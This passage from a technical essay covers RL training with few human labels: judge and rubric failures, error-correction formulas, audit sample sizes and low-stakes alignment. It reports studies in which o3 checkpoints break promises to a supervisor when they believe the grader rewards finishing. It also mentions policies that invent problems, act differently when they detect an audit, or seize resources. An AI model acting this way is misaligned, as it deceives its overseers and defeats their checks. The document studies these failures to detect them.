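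Outside labels can reverse this, at least in the example. If a share s of the updates on the question uses the true answer, correct responses gain on average only when s > 0.57 × (1 − s), or when s is above about 36%. As the wrong answer becomes almost universal, the required share approaches half. Labels on similar questions might also help, so the share of all questions that need labels could be much smaller.

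Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, describe the risk in similar terms. They note that one method from 2025 adds a reward for novelty to counteract the collapse that voting alone can cause. Their alternative gives the policy a higher reward when a separate model assigns its text a higher probability. The table shows how often judges preferred a trained policy with half a billion parameters to its untrained version.

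| Scorer | Win rate over the untrained policy |
|---|---|
| A network with random weights | 55.8% |
| The policy's own starting model | 63.0% |
| A larger model from another developer | 70.0% |

The separate scorer did better, but it was also more capable, so independence may explain only part of the difference. Even the self-scored policy improved, so a shared error does not make every short training run fail. Gorbett and Shirazi did no long runs, where collapse would be most likely, and used two language models as judges. They also warn that a policy could drift toward the scorer's style, since the reward measures how unsurprising a text is, not whether it is true.

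A small experiment suggests that models trained with no outside standard can develop in many different directions. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a model with 2 billion parameters rate its own answers from 0 to 9, without criteria, and trained it on those ratings for 600 steps. The experiment included 30 runs for each of two wordings of the rating request. All 60 runs used the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order, but all ended up different. Before training, the model always denied having feelings, but afterward many versions claimed to have them. Others became Party loyalists or wrote strings of hyphenated words, and one praised its own answer as "a full Band 10/10".

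Zhong calls this a toy project, and most of the prompts asked the model about itself, which can produce strange answers. Still, the random noise did not average out. Runs with the same wording differed only by chance, and early differences seem to have become permanent because the scorer changed along with the policy. Noise can turn into bias like this whenever a policy judges its own work, as in DeepSeek's V4 training, where rubrics and a few human annotations constrain the judging. Neither Gorbett and Shirazi nor Zhong mixed in human labels, so their results do not indicate how many would be enough.

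### Policies that learn to please the grader

A policy normally has to exploit a bias in its grader by chance before training can reinforce the behavior. A policy that reasons about its grader could instead work out what the grader rewards and exploit a new bias immediately.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies AI deception, tested for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). A policy that seeks its grader's approval behaves identically to one that follows its developer's wishes as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then measured how much the copies' behavior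 differed.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* applies its method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then cannot finish its task without it. The paper reports how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
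|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. A test with harmless differences in coding style showed the same upward trend in following the grader, while preferences between other parties changed little. The method also passed a reasonable check, in which a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests followed the grader far more than the original did. The difference between its two copies was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

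The trend may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the procedure on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That was one person's course project, but it is a reason not to assume that every such run produces a policy that seeks to please its grader.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, presents a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test such arguments.

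The covariance rule helps explain why a variety of environments could matter. Suppose a shortcut has a covariance of 1 with the reward in one environment and 0 in the others, while trying to please the grader has a covariance of 0.2 in every environment. With two environments, the shortcut's average covariance is 0.5, so it spreads faster than trying to please the grader. With 20 environments, the shortcut's average falls to 0.05, so trying to please the grader spreads faster.

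Højmark and colleagues varied the amount of training, and the toy model concerns its variety, so neither directly addresses the effect of the fraction of human labels. A developer who adds automatically scored environments makes training more varied and also lowers that fraction, so more reward-seeking in such a run would not show that the lower fraction was the cause.

### Whether more human labels would help

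The hypothesis treats human error as mostly random, but people make consistent mistakes too. Hurried annotators seem to have preferred copied summaries because they were easy to check, for example. A learned reward's total bias is the sum of two parts:

(what people's labels favor − gold reward) + (what the model favors − what people's labels favor)

More human labels reduce only the error that the reward model adds to people's own bias. If people overrate confident answers by 0.5 and the reward model adds another 0.2, the total is 0.7, and no number of similar labels will bring it below 0.5. A judge that overrates confident answers by 0.3 would be a better source of reward, even though it uses no new human labels.

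There is some evidence that strong judges can compete with people. In Google's RLAIF experiment, the policy trained on a model's labels gave harmless replies more often than the one trained on human labels. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the judges on their panel scored between 79.4 and 81.3 for agreement with expert graders, where 100 is perfect agreement. Expert graders agree with each other about as well. However, a judge that agrees with people this closely may also share their mistakes.

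One result suggests that human effort may change the kind of failure and not just the amount. Physicians' rubrics for HealthBench gave 22.5% of their weight to truth and to things an answer should avoid, compared with 8.6% in automatically generated rubrics. If people are better at anticipating what could go wrong, they may contribute more by writing criteria than by comparing answers. But Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on each kind of rubric to find out.

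The rubric experiments varied the judge, the planted bias, the model that wrote the rubric or the share of criteria left out. None varied the share of human labels and counted the resulting failures by type. A direct test would train the same policy on the same prompts for the same number of steps, with rewards based on, say, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 human labels. People who did not know which reward produced which response would then sort the failures by type. So far, the evidence that training exploits consistent errors is much stronger than the evidence that a smaller human share makes those errors dominant. The judge's quality, the content of the rubric and the length of training all clearly matter.

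### Signs and checks

A team can look for most of these failures while training is still running.

| Failure | Visible signs | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge credits criteria that the response does not meet | The training score rises while a stronger judge's score levels off or falls | Regrade the newly credited criteria with stronger judges and, for a sample, with people |
| The rubric omits something important | Answers grow longer and more complete but contain more false claims | Compare the trained policy with its starting model without showing the rubric |
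| The rubric rewards a false or unsupported answer | Confident answers to questions that the evidence cannot settle | Before training, have a model try to earn full marks with a bad answer |
| The judge favors a surface feature, such as self-praise | The feature spreads quickly among high-scoring responses | Score pairs of responses that differ only in that feature |
| The policy settles on a template | Repeated openings and headings, less variety, responses that reach the length limit | Read a random sample and track length and variety |
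| The policy reports problems that do not exist | Alarming findings in nearly every case | Include cases with nothing to find |
| A self-grading policy reinforces its own errors | Agreement or self-awarded scores rise, and repeated runs end in different places | Test on questions with known answers, and compare several runs |
| The policy tries to please its grader | It reasons about what the grader wants | Train two copies on opposite claims about the grader and compare their behavior |
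| People and the scoring model share a mistake | Often none, because all the scores agree | Have experts with more time and access to sources review a random sample |

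## Checking the result with held-out human labels

Most checks on a trained policy test for one kind of failure. A random audit can also count failures nobody anticipated, if reviewers recognize them. The team has people judge a random sample of the current policy's outputs and keeps those labels out of training. The failure rate in the sample estimates the failure rate among all outputs drawn the same way.

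### What a clean sample guarantees

Suppose people check 1,000 random outputs and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^1,000. This is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the team can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. For n checks without a failure,

95% upper bound ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. Drug safety specialists call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that they use it when a side effect never appeared in a trial.

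A failure rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 failures in 10 million outputs. Even if the team in the invented example used all 20,000 of its labels for an audit and found no failures, the upper bound would be 1,500 failures. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take 3 million checks with no failures, which would cost at least $6 million at $2 each. A single failure among the 1,000 outputs raises the upper bound to about 0.47%, and two raise it to about 0.63%.

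When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, as well as how many patients they studied. Thoroughness matters in audits too, because the bound covers only failures that reviewers would notice. If reviewers miss half of all failures, 1,000 clean checks rule out only failure rates above 0.6%. A slower review that catches every failure would reach the same bound with 500 clean outputs.

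A bound for all outputs also doesn't apply to each type of output. If 50 of the 1,000 outputs give medical advice and all 50 are clean, the bound for medical advice is about 6%. A team that worries about medical advice should sample it more heavily, then calculate the overall rate by weighting each type of request by how common it is.

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

A judge can grade far more outputs than people can, but its pass rate is biased. Let θ be the share of outputs that people would pass. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of these good outputs that it passes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad outputs that it passes. Then

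observed pass rate = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ)

θ = (observed pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.2, an observed pass rate of 76% means that (0.76 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2), or 80%, of outputs truly pass. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges, with a confidence interval that allows for error in the two estimated rates.

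Residual correction, which subtracts the judge's average error, is similar, but that error depends on the share of outputs that are good. In the example, the judge's average error is −4 percentage points. If only 40% of outputs were good, the same judge would pass 48% of all outputs, an error of +8 points. Subtracting the old error would give 52%, whereas the formula with two rates would correctly give 40%. The formula remains valid when the share of good outputs changes, as long as the judge's pass rates for good and bad outputs both stay the same.

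Training a policy against the judge can easily break that condition. Among bad outputs, training favors the ones that the judge passes, so the judge passes a growing share of them. If the FPR has risen to 0.5, an observed pass rate of 76% means that only (0.76 − 0.5)/0.4, or 65%, of outputs truly pass. A team that still used the old rates would report 80%, so the team has to measure the judge's rates again on random outputs from the new policy.

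The new measurement requires human labels, and the team may get a more precise estimate by using those labels directly. Suppose people label 1,000 random outputs in the original example, and the judge grades an unlimited number. With 95% confidence, the two-rate formula estimates the 80% pass rate to within 2.9 points, the human labels alone to within 2.5, and residual correction with the best scaling to within 1.9. The two-rate formula does worst because it ignores how many of the 1,000 outputs people passed. It is most useful when the team already has many labels from elsewhere and good reason to believe that the judge's rates still apply.

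### Error rates that do not carry over

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) measured on one model's outputs can be badly wrong for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges grade two models' answers to exam questions with known solutions. The difference TPR − FPR measures how well a judge separates good answers from bad ones, and is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. In mathematics, one judge, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.64 on one model's answers and 0.67 on the other's. In biology, it scored 0.18 and 0.53. Using one set of rates for both models reversed a comparison, making the worse model appear better with high apparent confidence.

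The formula also divides by TPR − FPR, which magnifies small errors when the judge is poor. If that difference is 0.18, a 2-point error in the observed pass rate becomes an 11-point error in the corrected one.

Sometimes the mismatch is obvious because the corrected value is impossible. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) measured judges' error rates on a full set of questions and used them to correct the judges' accuracy, mostly on easier subsets. Of the 35 corrected accuracies, 30 were above 100%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) found that one judge's error rate was 2% on a movie data set and 22% on Amazon products. Three of the four corrected rates for movies were below zero, because part of the correction relied on only three labels. The problem is harder to notice when the corrected value is plausible, as in the earlier example, where the outdated correction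 gives 80% and the truth is 65%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar, then corrected the results for 65,704 pairs using error rates from 164 checked pairs. None of the 164 compared two human reviewers. The paper assumes the same rates apply to such pairs, which it calls plausible but untested. A few dozen labels on human-human pairs would provide a rough test.

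Judges can also become less accurate as models improve, even if nobody trains those models against them. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained each of three models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, as a judge in three ways, using answers from older models. The judges then chose between right and wrong answers from newer models, which solved the same kind of mathematics problems about twice as often as the older ones. All nine judges did worse on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

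Training judges on the newer answers instead raised their accuracy on such answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so even if newer answers are harder to judge, that can't be the whole explanation. For one training method, Singh and colleagues also updated the old judges with newer answers, and two of the three updated judges did about as well as judges trained only on newer answers. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were also less accurate on questions they had not seen in training, by as much as 10.2 points.

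These judges are small and the answers came from models released in 2024 and early 2025, so the exact losses may not apply to current systems. The experiment also did not test the stronger effect of training a policy to exploit its judge. A judge's error rates are therefore best treated as specific to the policy version they were measured on.

### Testing with estimated error rates

Even freshly measured error rates are only estimates. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this uncertainty in a test of whether a policy's failure rate is below a chosen limit. The test is designed to have at most a 5% chance of certifying a policy whose failure rate is at or above that limit.

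It counts the outputs that the judge rejects. The judge in the original example rejects 80% of bad outputs and 10% of good ones. If the limit is 25% and the policy fails exactly that often, the judge will reject 0.8 × 25% + 0.1 × 75% = 27.5% of outputs on average. The policy passes only if the observed share is below 27.5% by at least

1.645 × √(0.275 × 0.725/N + 0.25² × 0.8 × 0.2/m₁ + 0.75² × 0.1 × 0.9/m₀)

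Here N is the number of outputs that only the judge graded. People labeled a separate set of m₁ bad outputs and m₀ good ones. The first term accounts for chance variation in the sample the judge graded, and the other two account for error in the judge's estimated rates. Suppose N is 10,000 and the judge rejects 24% of these outputs, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 20%.

| Human labels used to measure the judge | Highest rejection rate that passes | Does the policy pass? |
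|---|---|---|
| Rates treated as exactly known | 26.8% | Yes |
| 1,000 (200 bad, 800 good) | 25.6% | Yes |
| 100 (20 bad, 80 good) | 21.9% | No |

With only 100 human labels, the test cannot certify the policy, even though its estimated failure rate is well below the limit. More judge verdicts would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels.

Feng and colleagues report that the test controlled false certifications at 5% in simulations and on data sets of toxic comments and chatbot answers. The guarantee is approximate because their theorem allows the error probability to exceed 5% by amounts that shrink with the square root of the number of labels of each type. They warn that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare or there are very few human labels, and suggest exact binomial bounds in those cases.

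They also derive how good a judge has to be before this test is more likely to certify a good policy than a test on the human labels alone. The judge in the example is not good enough, but one that was right 90% of the time on both good and bad outputs would be just good enough. In their experiments, tests based on residual correction usually certified good policies more often than their own test did. Their test has the advantage of showing which kind of mistake the judge makes, which helps a team choose a better judge.

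### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that no method of combining the two kinds of label can save very much when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Such a judge cannot reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many outputs it grades. The theorem makes four assumptions:

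- People and the judge each give an output a pass or a fail.
- People label a random sample of outputs.
- The estimate must be right on average whatever the judge's error rates are, and it can use only the two sets of labels, not the content of the outputs.
- The judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the model's outputs pass.

Here, "no more accurate" refers to the last assumption. The comparison is fair when judging an answer is about as hard as writing one.

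The reason for the limit is fairly simple. If a model's outputs pass with probability b, the variance of one result is b(1 − b). The judge's verdict changes the probability of a pass to some value r, which leaves a variance of r(1 − r). Someone who guessed "pass" with probability r would be wrong with probability 2r(1 − r), so the remaining variance is half the error rate of such guesses. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge is no more accurate than the model, this error rate is at least 1 − b on average. The remaining variance is then at least (1 − b)/2. As a share of the original variance, that is

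[(1 − b)/2] / [b(1 − b)] = 1/(2b)

The share of variance that remains when the judge is used is never less than half, and the number of human labels needed is proportional to it. For a model that passes 90% of the time, the share is at least 56%, so an estimate from 1,000 human labels with the judge is no more precise than one from about 1,800 without it.

By the same argument, a better judge can reduce the number of human labels by more, up to three quarters if its guesses are wrong half as often as the model fails. A judge could be this accurate when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

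The savings were smaller in practice. Dorner and colleagues calculated the most human labels that various judges could save on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons. A human label used with a judge was worth less than two used alone, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. This was true even when GPT-4 judged the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B. In the earlier studies they reviewed, a label used with a judge was rarely worth more than 1.5 used alone. The models in these experiments are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models a team uses.

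The judge's labels help less when the evaluated model gets every question right that the judge does, and some others. On questions with two possible answers, a human label combined with the judge's labels is then worth at most 1.125 human labels used alone. The judge marks the model wrong on exactly the questions where only the model is right, so the best of several such models gets the lowest score.

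For comparisons between two policies, the theorem often doesn't apply, because a judge can easily agree with people more often than one policy beats the other. The savings in human labels are still modest. If people are evenly split and the judge's errors are symmetric, the judge has to agree with people about 85% of the time to halve the number of human labels needed. The evaluator in Banerjee and colleagues' fixed-budget experiments agreed with people less often than that.

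A team can get somewhat more out of its labels by accepting estimates that may be slightly biased. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, keeping the error rates within ranges that are plausible given the human labels. When they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence, the mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than with the best alternative, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. If all of that error were random, a 30% reduction would be equivalent to having about 1.4 times as many labels.

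*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) selects which outputs people label to estimate how closely a judge's scores agree with human scores. The method draws 20 random subsets and measures the judge's agreement with several other models on each one. People then label the subset where that agreement is closest to its value on the full data set. This reduced the average estimation error by 18.7% compared with a random subset, and the number of labels needed by 32.5%. But the other models may share the judge's mistakes, and the chosen subset is no longer a random sample. Random sampling seems safer for a final audit because the simple bounds depend on it.

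### Reusing an audit set

An audit becomes less reliable if the team also uses it to choose a policy. Suppose a team saves 20 checkpoints of the policy during training, and people compare 100 outputs from each with the starting model's outputs. Even if all 20 checkpoints are exactly as good as the starting model, each win rate will vary by about 5 percentage points by chance, and the best of the 20 will appear to win about 59% of the time. If the team chose that checkpoint, it would report an improvement that does not exist.

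The same thing happens when a team tries many reward models or judges on one set of labeled pairs. If 20 reward models are all 70% accurate and their errors are independent, the top scorer will get about 74% on 500 pairs. The exaggeration is smaller if the models make many of the same mistakes.

Repeated tests also make a false certification more likely. If 20 policies all fail slightly too often and each has a 5% chance of passing an independent test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Feng and colleagues recommend choosing the judge on a separate set of labels. If reuse is unavoidable, they recommend a correction such as Bonferroni's, which divides the permitted error probability by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each may have an error probability of only 0.25%, and the bound from 1,000 clean checks doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%.

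This correction assumes that the team listed its candidates in advance. If engineers read the failures in the audit and change the reward to prevent them, the next policy has in effect trained on the audit set. It may do well on those prompts while making the same mistakes on others. The team can learn a lot from reading the failures, but it then needs new labels to measure the result.

### Dividing the labels

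The team can hold out 2,000 of its 20,000 comparisons for an audit with little loss in training. By Aouad and colleagues' √(log M) rule for the peak gold reward, training on the remaining 18,000 lowers that term by only about 0.5%. With the held-out labels, the team can measure a win rate to within about 2.2 points or, if it finds no failures, bound the failure rate at 0.15%.

An audit can also be too small to be useful. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 checked cases for each version of a model's instructions. Correcting the automatic scores changed the difference between two versions from 11.3 points to 3.2, while the main rater put it at 7.0. The paper concludes that 48 cases were too few for a precise corrected result.

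The next table shows one way to divide 20,000 labels. No experiment has tested this division, and the best one will depend on the task.

| Use | Labels | Outputs that people label |
|---|---|---|
| Training the first reward model | 13,000 | Varied responses from the starting policy |
| Queries during training | 4,000 | 3,000 chosen by uncertainty and 1,000 at random, all from the current policy |
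| Choosing a checkpoint and measuring the judge | 1,000 | Random outputs from the leading checkpoints |
| Final audit | 2,000 | Random outputs from the chosen policy |

If the reward model scores each of the 1,000 random queries before people label it, the labels measure the model's accuracy on the current policy, and the team can then train on them. The 3,000 uncertain pairs would make the reward model look worse than it is, because the team chose them for being difficult. Nobody should look at the final audit until the team has chosen a policy.

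A team whose policy could do serious harm should spend more on the audit. It should also keep some labels unused for a second audit, in case the first reveals a problem that requires more training.

### What the guarantees cover

The guarantees available with few human labels cover quite different things.

| Guarantee | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The average quality or failure rate of the sampled policy | Random outputs and competent reviewers | Other policies, other types of prompts and failures that reviewers miss |
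| The policy is nearly as good as any policy that the labels cover well | Pessimistic training, good coverage and a correct estimate of the reward model's uncertainty | Whether these assumptions hold for a neural network |
| No rare, severe failures | No audit of ordinary size can provide this | Almost everything |
| Good behavior on outputs unlike those sampled | No random sample can provide this | Almost everything |

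The first guarantee is the strongest in practice because it needs no assumptions about how the reward model or the policy works. It depends on the number of audit labels, not the label fraction, so an audit of 1,000 outputs is equally informative whether a model supplied a million training rewards or a billion.

The second guarantee limits *regret*, which is how much worse a policy does than the best alternative. An audit cannot verify this guarantee directly, because nobody has the best policy to compare with. If people prefer the new policy to the starting model 70% of the time, that shows an improvement, but not how much better another policy could be.

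Random sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. If a policy makes a disastrous mistake once in 100,000 outputs, an audit of 1,000 outputs has a 1% chance of including one, yet the policy would make about 100 such mistakes in 10 million outputs. The bound also doesn't cover situations missing from the sample, such as a new type of request or a policy that behaves differently when it detects an audit. A deliberate search can find some failures, but finding none doesn't establish a failure rate, because the search doesn't sample ordinary use at random.

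### When random checks are enough

Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) describes a situation where guarantees about average behavior are enough. Decisions are *low-stakes* if no small number of them matters much, so people care only about average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The system must also be unable to corrupt its training or seize resources before retraining can change its behavior.

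In such a setting, developers can train on the decisions that arise, so they do not need to predict every difficult case. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but new data corrects it before large losses accumulate.

Christiano makes this more precise by comparing the system with an aligned one over T decisions. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can matter and k the number of decisions before retraining takes effect. Replacing the system's decisions with the aligned system's one at a time turns the total loss into a sum of losses from single decisions, which are what training reduces. The goal is a total loss of at most a constant times

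ρ × k × √T

The bound on the average loss per decision is then proportional to ρk/√T, which shrinks as the system makes more decisions. Suppose k is 1,000 and the constant is 1. After a million decisions, the bound is ρ, which is no better than assuming that every decision is as bad as possible. After 100 million decisions, the bound is ρ/10.

The argument relies on a training signal that is right on average about the value of each decision. Randomly sampled human labels can provide one if people judge well, but retraining on the scores of a consistently biased reward model would preserve its bias. The mathematical guarantee also covers only convex losses, which have no suboptimal local minima where training can get stuck. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks but does not prove it.

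A system can cause harm even when each of its decisions has low stakes. Christiano describes a world in which every large change happens in thousands of tiny steps. Things can get steadily worse if people cannot understand the individual steps, so random checks help only if the reviewers can recognize a bad one.

Unlike in a one-time audit, the share of outputs that people check also matters. Suppose people check one output in 512 at random while the policy is in use, the same proportion as in the invented training run. A new kind of failure will then occur 512 times, on average, before it appears in a checked output, however rare it is. That takes a day for a common failure and may take years for a rare one. The team reaches a 95% chance of having caught the failure at least once only after it has occurred about 1,500 times. If retraining needs 20 labeled examples to correct the behavior,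 about 10,000 failures will occur first.

A team can therefore ask whether it could tolerate that many failures of a given kind. It probably could if a writing assistant sometimes formats a list badly, so random checks with regular retraining are enough. But one failure may be too many for an agent that can delete a company's records, in which case people or a reliable program would have to approve every deletion.
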